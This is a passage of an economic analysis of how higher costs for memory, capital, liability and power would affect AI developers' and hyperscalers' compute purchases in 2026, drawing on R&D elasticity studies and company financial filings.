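The response also varied by industry. The estimated elasticity was about 1.5 for scientific and other instruments and 1.3 for drugs. For radio, television and communication equipment it was 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero.

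Hall and van Reenen (1999) reviewed the wider evidence in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* and concluded that an elasticity of around 1 was a good rough figure, though results varied a lot between studies. Early studies of the US tax credit, which used data up to 1983, found weaker responses than later ones, partly because companies took time to adjust. A buyer with a fixed budget would have an elasticity of 1, but there are several reasons to think the real response is smaller.

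A tax credit gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary expenses as research. The share of US research spending that qualified for the credit grew sharply between 1980 and 1981, the year it took effect, and Hall and van Reenen suspect that relabeling explains some of that growth. They also cite estimates based on ordinary changes in the price of research, which avoid this problem. These estimates give elasticities of about 0.13 in the short run and 0.5 in the long run, but they come from only a few studies with weak price data.

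Higher pay is another reason. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to study the effects of higher government R&D spending. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so a significant part of the extra money raised the pay of people already working in the field. Pay rose the most for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is often related to defense. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers did not get similar raises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study. That pattern supports the view that government money caused the increases.

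Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If that correction applies to an elasticity of 1, the true figure is about 0.7. The same process should work in reverse when research becomes less profitable, with some of the loss coming out of scientists' pay and the amount of research falling by less than the spending.

Some research also moves to another country instead of disappearing. Bloom and colleagues found that companies did less R&D at home when it became cheaper abroad. Domestic and foreign costs had opposite effects, close enough in size that they could have been equal. If they were equal, a cost increase in every country at once would not reduce R&D at all. Their method cannot test this, because it removes any change that affects all the countries in the same year.

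### What carries over to AI

These industries spent most of their research money on people, whereas AI developers spend most of theirs on compute. Equipment and buildings made up only 10 to 13 percent of business R&D spending in the countries that Hall and van Reenen reviewed. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how much results depended on compute and on researchers' skill, using data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. They concluded that a company doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as US research in science and engineering.

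The difference matters because of a standard formula for a buyer's elasticity, which Bloom and colleagues also use:

e = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the input's share of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the buyer switches to other inputs, such as from compute to staff, and η measures how much the buyer cuts back the whole activity when its overall cost rises. In the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, R&D was about 2 percent of total costs, so nearly all of the response came from substitution.

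Compute is a much larger share of the cost of AI research. By Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025, s is about 0.6, excluding the compute used to serve customers. If the developer has a fixed research budget, η is 1, so its elasticity of demand for compute is 0.4σ + 0.6.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. In their basic model, σ was about 2.6, which would mean developers could easily replace compute with staff. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ was close to zero, which would mean extra researchers were of little use without extra compute.

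A σ of zero gives an elasticity of 0.6, and a σ of 2.6 gives 1.6. With compute growing 5 times a year, a 50 percent increase in its cost would therefore cause a delay of roughly two to five months. The range is wide because the data are weak: Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

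An AI developer could adjust fully to a price increase in well under four years, the time that companies in the older R&D data took to make half of their adjustment. Jensen and colleagues point out that buyers can change how much compute they have more easily than how many researchers they employ. A developer that rents chips can cut its order when a contract ends, although the owner of a half-built data center has less freedom.

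The principle behind the findings on scientists' pay also applies to AI chips, which are developers' largest expense and whose supply cannot grow quickly. If costs rise for every developer, the price of chips may fall before anyone buys fewer of them. The R&D studies cannot show how large this effect would be, because they compared companies or countries whose costs had changed by different amounts.

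### How liability affected medical implants

Legal liability can reduce innovation by driving away suppliers, an effect that its direct cost does not show. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies this in the US market for medical implants. Large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied the plastics and silicone for many implants, but they also sold to many other industries, so implants brought in little of their revenue. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and had far more money. Similar lawsuits over breast implants followed, and many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

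Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other devices, and the decline grew as more suppliers left. US companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers outside the US. The suppliers' patents on plastics did not decline, because most of their customers were in other industries.

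In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law.

Liability does not usually have such a large effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which higher liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because liability encouraged companies to develop safer products. In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits reduced the number of new devices in the affected category but did not slow patenting, and that companies seemed to respond by developing safer devices.

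The implant case suggests that AI developers could lose suppliers that can easily do without their business. Nvidia is unlikely to leave, because AI chips are its main business, and the hyperscalers have invested too much in AI to give it up over a modest legal risk. An insurer that earns little from AI developers could more easily decide that the risk wasn't worth taking. If a developer couldn't operate without that insurance and no one else offered it, the insurer's withdrawal would act as a quantity limit.

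## What happened when memory prices rose in 2025 and 2026

The price of server memory is on course to rise about sixfold between mid-2025 and the end of 2026. *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, puts the increase in contract prices at 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and about 270 percent in 2026. Prices of solid-state drives for servers are on course to rise about 4.5-fold over the same period. Memory is a large part of hardware costs, so this is the closest recent test of how AI companies respond when a major input becomes much more expensive.

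### Why AI servers need so much memory

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters. The chips running it read many of them from memory for each word or part of a word they produce. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The system also stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress, so long tasks and many users require more memory. If the memory is too small or too slow, expensive processors sit idle.

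The fastest memory in an AI server is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory of computers. The stacks sit beside the processor in the chip package and supply it with data, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains. The server also has ordinary DRAM modules for its general-purpose processors and flash memory (NAND) in its solid-state drives. Spending on the components of AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of that increase to HBM.

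### Why supply could not expand quickly

Memory makers cannot raise output much without new factories. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes multibillion-dollar plants that take years to build and then need much more time to reach volume production. Deloitte (2026) puts the whole process at three to five years. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) expected the number of silicon wafers entering DRAM production to grow by only 6 to 8 percent a year, and reported that major producers held three to four weeks of stock. The shift to HBM made the shortage worse, because HBM uses about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

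Buyers could not get more of some products at any price. SK Hynix, the leading producer of HBM, had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for major products, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Producers would need to raise output by about 12 percent a year for two years to close the gap between supply and demand, but TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites a projection of 7.5 percent. Forecasts of when the shortage will ease vary. IntuitionLabs (2026) lists a new SK Hynix site that should have its first production space in February 2027, with others following in 2028 and 2029. Deloitte does not expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030.

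AI companies could still get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules will take 51 percent of all DRAM output in 2026, measured in bits. This source is limited, because server buyers could only about double their supply even if everyone else got nothing.

### How much of the spending is price

SemiAnalysis estimated that memory made up about 8 percent of hyperscalers' capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, the firm expected the share to reach about 30 percent that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). In August, TrendForce put the share at 47 percent.

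An estimate by the bank RBC falls between the two. RBC expected the top hyperscalers to spend $237 billion on data center memory in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025, according to Business Insider's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*. Projected capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was then close to $600 billion, so memory would account for about 40 percent of it.

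| Estimate | DRAM price in 2026 | Memory's share in 2026 | Memory's share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | more than doubles | about 30% | 36% |
| RBC | more than doubles | about 40% | not given |
| TrendForce | up about 270% (server DRAM) | 47% | 68% |

Much of the gap comes from the price forecasts. Suppose memory is 30 percent of spending when its price doubles. If the price instead rises 270 percent, to 3.7 times its old level, and companies buy the same equipment, the share becomes 44 percent. This calculation overstates the effect, because 270 percent is the rise over the year, and the average price in 2026 went up by less. Nvidia's buying terms may explain some of the rest. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia pays far less for DRAM than the hyperscalers do, so an estimate that valued the memory in Nvidia's servers at market prices would be too high.

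TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50 percent in 2027. Under its forecast of memory's share of that spending, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent, while under SemiAnalysis's forecast it would rise by 37 percent.

RBC attributed about $98 billion of the $130 billion increase in memory spending to higher prices. The memory the hyperscalers planned to buy in 2026 would have cost about $139 billion at 2025 prices, so they planned to buy roughly 30 percent more memory and pay about 70 percent more per unit. Higher memory prices accounted for about a third of the growth in their total capital spending. The 2026 budgets therefore overstate how fast compute is growing.

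### How Microsoft and Meta responded

In April 2026 Microsoft forecast about $190 billion of capital spending for the calendar year and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices. Even with that budget, it expected to remain short of capacity through at least the end of the year.

Microsoft later lowered its capital spending forecast to about $170 billion, but the reduction does not show that higher memory prices led it to buy less. About $15 billion of the reduction came from an accounting change that moved some future data center leases out of capital spending, according to CFO Dive. The rest came from other companies delivering capacity late, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

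Meta (2026) raised its planned spending for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, mainly because of component prices. This is close to what a company would do if it were buying a fixed amount of hardware. Amazon did not raise its forecast that week, according to index.vn. A company that keeps its budget unchanged when prices rise gets less hardware than it planned, unless it had already allowed for the increase or fixed its prices by contract. How long companies can keep raising their budgets depends on their cash flow and lenders.

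Microsoft's figures imply that the same equipment and buildings cost it about 15 percent more ($25 billion on top of $165 billion). RBC's figures imply an increase of about 20 percent for the hyperscalers as a group. If memory made up 47 percent of spending and cost twice as much on average as in 2025, the increase would be about 31 percent. Electricity prices would have to roughly triple to add as much to a data center's yearly cost as the 15 percent increase does.

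Microsoft's statement fits the lower estimates of memory's share better. If memory made up 47 percent of its $190 billion and had doubled in price, the increase would account for about $45 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft reported. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it used, and long-term contracts may have protected it from part of the rise.

### Whether buyers got less compute

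If the hyperscalers had kept their budgets fixed, a cost increase of 15 to 31 percent would have reduced the compute they bought by 13 to 24 percent. With chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the reduction would have amounted to a delay of about two to three and a half months.

Growth in chip sales did not clearly slow when memory prices rose. Epoch AI found that sales were growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and that growth slowed to its current rate in 2024, so the large slowdown came before the price rise. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

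Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and the total compute shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but in its November 2026 comparison, compute capacity grows 2.6 times in a year. Growth would probably have slowed somewhat even without higher memory prices, because when yearly additions grow 2.5 times a year, growth in the total stock gradually settles at the same rate.

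These data are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 percent interval that spans a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a shortfall of 13 to 24 percent could easily go undetected. Sales also respond to memory prices with a delay because, according to Epoch AI, chip makers need the HBM at least eight weeks before a finished chip ships.

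Much of the cost increase may be still to come. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027. With HBM at 63 percent of component spending, that would raise the cost of an AI chip's components by 44 to 88 percent. Buyers would probably face a smaller percentage increase, because Nvidia sells its chips for much more than the components cost. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 chip to rise by up to 20 percent by the end of 2026, largely because of memory prices.

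### Systems that use less memory

Companies can also respond by using less memory for each unit of compute. TrendForce forecasts that the supply of server DRAM and HBM will grow by 27 percent in 2027. For chip capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each gigabyte of new memory will have to support about twice as much compute as in 2026.

TrendForce describes several ways to respond to higher memory prices. Cloud companies can change the DRAM modules in their servers, and chip designers can put less HBM on future AI chips. Companies are also exploring chips with a model's architecture built permanently into the silicon. Deloitte suggests that memory makers consider chips that hold more data in small, fast memory on the processor, and designs that do calculations close to where the data is stored.

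Each option has a drawback. A chip with less HBM holds less of a model, so a large model has to run across more chips, which spend more time exchanging data. A chip built around one model architecture may be of little use if the next model has a different one.

Counts of H100-equivalents would not show this loss, because they measure how many operations a chip can perform but not its memory. Epoch AI's separate index of inference performance includes memory and the connections between chips. It shows no sign of a loss so far, since the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than the number of operations chips could perform in the year to November 2026.

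Better software reduces the need for new hardware of every kind. Microsoft increased the throughput of its Copilot AI workloads by more than 50 percent in one quarter of 2026 and sold customers the unused capacity it found on its general-purpose processors. It had reason to do this regardless of memory prices, because customers wanted more capacity than it could supply.

### Why an imposed cost could have a different effect

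Memory became expensive largely because AI companies wanted more of it than the industry could make. According to RBC, hyperscalers were buying 30 percent more memory at prices 70 percent higher. Both the price and the amount sold rose because demand grew faster than supply. These figures do not show how much memory hyperscalers would have bought if their demand had stayed the same and the price had risen for another reason.

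In 2026 the boom that made memory expensive also gave cloud companies more revenue to pay for it. Microsoft justified its April budget partly by citing stronger demand and growing use of its products. A tax, a permit fee or a legal settlement raises costs without making compute more valuable to the buyer. A company facing a 20 percent cost increase in a year of flat demand might well cancel projects that Microsoft and Meta kept.

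A tax or other imposed cost, however, might reduce compute very little while the shortage lasts, because memory makers and chip designers would absorb most of it. Over several years, its effects would differ more from those of a price rise, because high prices give memory makers the money and a reason to build factories, and a tax would not. Deloitte expects capital spending at the three largest memory makers to rise by nearly 340 percent between 2024 and 2027.

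Makers of personal computers and phones faced something closer to an imposed cost, because AI demand raised the price of the memory they buy. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) describes expensive memory as holding back the recovery of both markets. In April 2026 Microsoft expected its revenue from Windows licenses on new PCs to fall by a percentage in the high teens in the next quarter. It attributed about 6 percentage points of that decline to a smaller PC market, because memory costs were pushing up prices. In the third quarter this revenue was 27 percent lower than a year earlier, though manufacturers were also using up stock and the end of support for Windows 10 had boosted sales in 2025. AI developers might cut back less than PC buyers, because PC buyers can often keep an old machine for another year without losing anything to a competitor.

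## Who can pay: cash-rich cloud companies and borrowing developers

Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from their other businesses, so they could raise their 2026 budgets when memory became more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses and pay for compute with fast-growing revenue, debt and money from new shareholders. This difference narrowed during 2026 because the cloud companies' spending grew faster than the cash coming in.

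### Capital spending and free cash flow

In October 2026 Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their January plans at about $640 billion. The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The table combines Fitzgerald's spending figures with cash flows from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), which come from the companies' quarterly results. Figures are in billions of dollars.

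| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Total | 720–740 | 210 | −26.1 |

Amazon had the largest shortfall, spending $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the 12 months to September. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow was negative partly because of a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union and a growing stock of AI chips for sale to other companies. Without the fine, it would still have been about −$4 billion. Microsoft's free cash flow remained positive, although late deliveries from suppliers kept its spending about $5 billion below plan.

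In the 12 months to September, the four companies together had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. If everything they plan to buy in 2026 cost 10 percent more, they would need another $72–74 billion, which is more than their latest free cash flow and about a third of the previous year's.

A company with negative free cash flow can still pay. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities that it can sell quickly (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Gerut reports that Meta is also moving investment from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI and creating a new class of shares, which it could sell to raise more money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan."

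Spending plans are still growing. Analysts expect technology companies to spend $1.2 trillion on infrastructure in 2027, up from $790 billion in 2026, according to Gerut, whose figures cover more companies than the four above. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also extrapolates past growth to more than $1 trillion in 2027. The credit rating agency S&P expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at a group of six companies (those four plus Oracle and SpaceX), with no recovery until 2029.

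### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had $10 billion. Both were growing by nearly 50 percent a quarter. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

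Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was at least $8.3 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure at more than half of the company's $34.5 billion in expenses over nine months, and $8.9 billion of that compute spending came in the first half. Anthropic therefore earned about two dollars in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on compute. In the first half of 2025 it earned about 50 cents, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

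OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Those losses exclude employees' stock pay, which added $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI has not published its compute spending for 2026, but its costs before stock pay were about $21 billion in the third quarter. If compute made up about half of that, as its 2025 payments to Microsoft suggest it did that year, OpenAI paid roughly $10 billion for compute in the quarter.

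Investors cover the gap. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

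Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion by 2045, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Its reserves and share sale proceeds would cover the first sum about three times over, but only half of the second. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would bring in about another $290 billion by the end of 2030, leaving about $70 billion after these payments for staff and everything else. Those other costs came to as much as $17 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though some of that was stock pay and other non-cash charges. Anthropic therefore probably needs its revenue to keep growing, though much slower growth than in 2026 should be enough.

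Anthropic's customers have made no commitments to match its own commitments to buy compute. Usage-based fees brought in about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, and many customers can cut back or leave with little notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's revenue has already fallen short of expectations. In October it reported about $50 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), $20 billion less than it had told investors to expect a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

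### How a higher cost reaches a company that rents

When chips or power become more expensive, the owner of the data center pays first. The rental contract determines when and how much the developer pays.

A long fixed-price contract protects a developer from rising costs only while the supplier is bound by it. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Under one of them, Anthropic pays SpaceX a fixed $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, so SpaceX earns less if its costs rise. But either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. If market rents rose far enough, SpaceX could threaten to leave unless Anthropic paid more, so the protection may last only three months.

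Short contracts pass on a price increase almost at once. For example, $5 billion of short-term compute helped push Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter. Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Short-term rentals may have made up as much as 60 percent of its compute bill that quarter, and they helped reduce its operating margin from 19 to 15 percent, measured before stock pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic rented the expensive compute anyway, which is direct evidence that a developer with money and waiting customers will pay more rather than go without.

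Minimum commitments limit how far a developer can cut back. Anthropic has promised at least $121 billion or so to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, about $276 billion in total, even if it leaves some of the capacity unused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity. If a contract lets the provider raise its rates, the developer may spend the minimum and still get less compute than it planned. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's total commitments are easier to escape, because Anthropic can end those agreements or they depend on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet.

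Old contracts protect a developer less from price increases when its compute is growing fast. If its compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 percent of what it uses at the end of the year is new. It avoids a price increase on the new compute only if it agreed on prices in advance, which is one advantage of signing contracts years ahead.

Some of Anthropic's newer agreements expose it more directly to hardware prices. It will lease chips itself and place them in data centers that other companies build, power and run, rather than rent everything from a cloud company. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure, Google up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion.

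Loans from suppliers let a developer delay paying for a price increase, but the developer then owes interest on it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom charges 9 percent interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole $42 billion at once and paid nothing until the end of five years, it would owe about $65 billion. If chip prices rose 10 percent and Anthropic borrowed the difference on the same terms, it would repay about 15 percent of the original price to cover the increase.

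### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. The Bank of England estimates their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations in October. Much of this money is due over many years, and the companies expect revenue from the same data centers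 to help pay it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others.

Anthropic's relationships with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are circular, because the three companies own shares in it, buy its models and sell it compute. If Anthropic's revenue fell well short of its plans, all three could lose sales while their shares in it lost value, and Google and Amazon might also have loans outstanding. The hyperscalers' ability to pay for new data centers therefore depends partly on the developers' ability to pay rent. Specialist cloud companies such as Lambda and Nscale, which also supply Anthropic, are more exposed because they have no large business outside computing.

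The Bank's warning is about financial stability, and it doesn't forecast slower AI progress. But worried lenders would charge more or lend less, and either would affect how much compute companies can buy.

### Interest rates and lenders' confidence

A rise in interest rates makes compute more expensive even if chip prices stay the same, because the capital recovery factor rises with the return that investors require. For servers that last five years, the factor is 0.237 at a required return of 6 percent and 0.257 at 9 percent. On the $30 billion of equipment in a 1-gigawatt data center, that difference adds about $590 million a year, the same amount that doubling the price of electricity would add.

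Buildings last longer than servers, so their yearly cost is more sensitive to interest rates. When the cost of a building is spread over 15 years, the same increase in required return raises its yearly cost by about 20 percent, compared with 8 percent for servers. These increases apply only to new projects and to loans that companies have to renew. A company that has already borrowed at a fixed rate keeps paying that rate.

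According to the Bank of England, governments in several advanced economies already pay close to the highest interest rates in two decades, partly because of higher energy prices. The Bank adds that AI investment may also be pushing rates up by increasing demand for capital. If so, the AI boom is raising borrowing costs, as it has raised memory prices.

Shareholders' confidence similarly affects companies that raise money by selling stock. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can raise $5 billion by selling 0.4 percent of itself, but at $250 billion it would have to sell 2 percent. At a lower valuation, the existing owners give up a larger share of the company for each chip, even if the chip's price in dollars has not changed.

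If confidence falls far enough, developers face a limit on how much they can borrow, because lenders usually refuse risky borrowers before raising the rate to 30 or 40 percent. Funding can also disappear when a developer needs it most. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic missed them, it could lose that funding when its revenue was already short.

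### A 10 percent increase for each kind of payer

The table shows how a 10 percent rise in the price of compute would affect a hyperscaler that spends $200 billion a year on compute, close to Alphabet's total capital spending, and a developer that spends $50 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI were probably spending at a yearly rate of $33–40 billion in the third quarter, so both could soon reach $50 billion. The interest rates are examples.

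| | Hyperscaler | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on compute | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Extra cost of buying the same amount | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly interest if it borrows the extra sum | $1.2 billion at 6% | $450 million at 9% |
| Loss of compute if its budget is fixed | 9% | 9% |
| Delay if its budget is fixed | 38 days, with compute growing 2.5× a year | 22 days, with compute growing 5× a year |

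The two extra costs overlap if the developer rents from the hyperscaler, because part of the developer's $5 billion then pays the hyperscaler back.

For the hyperscaler, the increase comes to $5 billion a quarter. Microsoft could have paid that in the third quarter of 2026 and still had more than $13 billion of free cash flow. Alphabet's shortfall would have grown from $9 billion to about $14 billion, and it would have had to draw on reserves or borrow to cover it. Reported profit would fall more gradually. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years, so spending an extra $20 billion on them would reduce its profit by about $3.3 billion in each of those years. A hyperscaler would probably reduce its cash reserves, share buybacks or projects outside AI before it reduced compute.

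Developers have less money to spare than cloud companies. An extra cost of $1.25 billion a quarter would have taken about half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter and made OpenAI's operating loss 11 percent larger. Selling shares would be the easiest way to cover it. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a year of the extra cost, $5 billion, is a third of one percent of the company. Raising prices would be harder, because developers are cutting them to win customers. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

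If the developer can't raise the money and has to cut compute, it would probably protect the compute that serves customers, because that brings in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If the whole cut fell on that share, a 9 percent loss of total compute would leave 15 percent less for research and training, and the delay in that compute would be 37 days instead of 22. A shortage of money could therefore slow new models more than the loss of total compute would suggest.

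Long contracts would reduce the increase at first. If 40 percent of its bill were short-term and the rest fixed, the developer would pay an extra $2 billion in the first year.

### Would buyers absorb the next increase?

The companies' recent behavior suggests they would absorb most of a 10 percent increase. In the third quarter, cloud revenue rose by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Investors bought Anthropic's shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, during a week of turmoil at Nvidia. The shares then rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

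Rivalry gives each company another reason to keep spending, since one that cuts back alone may lose customers to the others. But to buy the same amount of compute at a higher price, companies would have to spend more. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, competition holds spending constant, so a higher price still means less compute.

The next cost increase could force the four largest spenders to buy less compute. Until 2025, they could pay for an increase from leftover cash, but now they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Borrowing the full $72–74 billion would raise hyperscalers' AI bond sales by about a quarter, from roughly 8 percent of all highly rated corporate bonds to just under 10 percent. Lenders could probably supply that in a calm market, but the same companies also want to increase their spending by half in 2027. If investors cap the total, the companies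 will have fixed budgets, and any cost increase will reduce the amount of compute they can buy.

Share prices give some support to this view. Alphabet's stock fell 12.6 percent after its October results, its largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's fell 7 percent after it raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion. Investors responded much better to Microsoft's results, which showed positive cash flow. Neither fall can be attributed to AI spending alone, because Alphabet's advertising revenue had also disappointed and Meta had just reported large legal costs.

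A 10 percent cost increase in late 2026 would probably have made the hyperscalers spend more but left them with almost as much compute. The same increase would be more dangerous for OpenAI, which loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns and depends on investors to cover the loss. The risk for both rises with the size of their plans. A cost increase combined with a fall in confidence could have a much larger effect than either alone, because it would make projects less profitable just as lenders became more reluctant to fund them.

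Several signs would show that money had begun to limit compute:

- A hyperscaler lowers its spending plan and cites weak returns or the cost of borrowing. Microsoft's reduction in October does not count, because late deliveries caused it.
- Bond investors demand much higher interest from AI companies than from governments, or a large bond sale fails.
- Anthropic cancels some of the $214 billion of commitments that it can escape, or a developer has to raise money at a lower valuation than before.
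- Rental prices for AI chips fall while the cost of new hardware rises.

The last sign, rents falling while hardware becomes more expensive, would be the most informative. It would mean that customers could no longer pay for all the compute on offer, which would give cloud companies reason to order fewer chips. In early 2026, by contrast, rents and hardware costs rose together because developers wanted more compute than suppliers could deliver.

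## When power and permits cost time instead of money

A developer willing to pay double for electricity may still wait years to get it. Utilities charge regulated rates and don't sell places in their connection queues to the highest bidder. Equipment makers accept higher bids, but only for machines their existing factories can produce.

### Why money does not shorten the wait

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. Among the sites in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Power becomes the limit when getting it takes longer than construction. If a grid connection takes four years and is requested when construction starts, a site that takes 25 months to build sits idle for 23 months.

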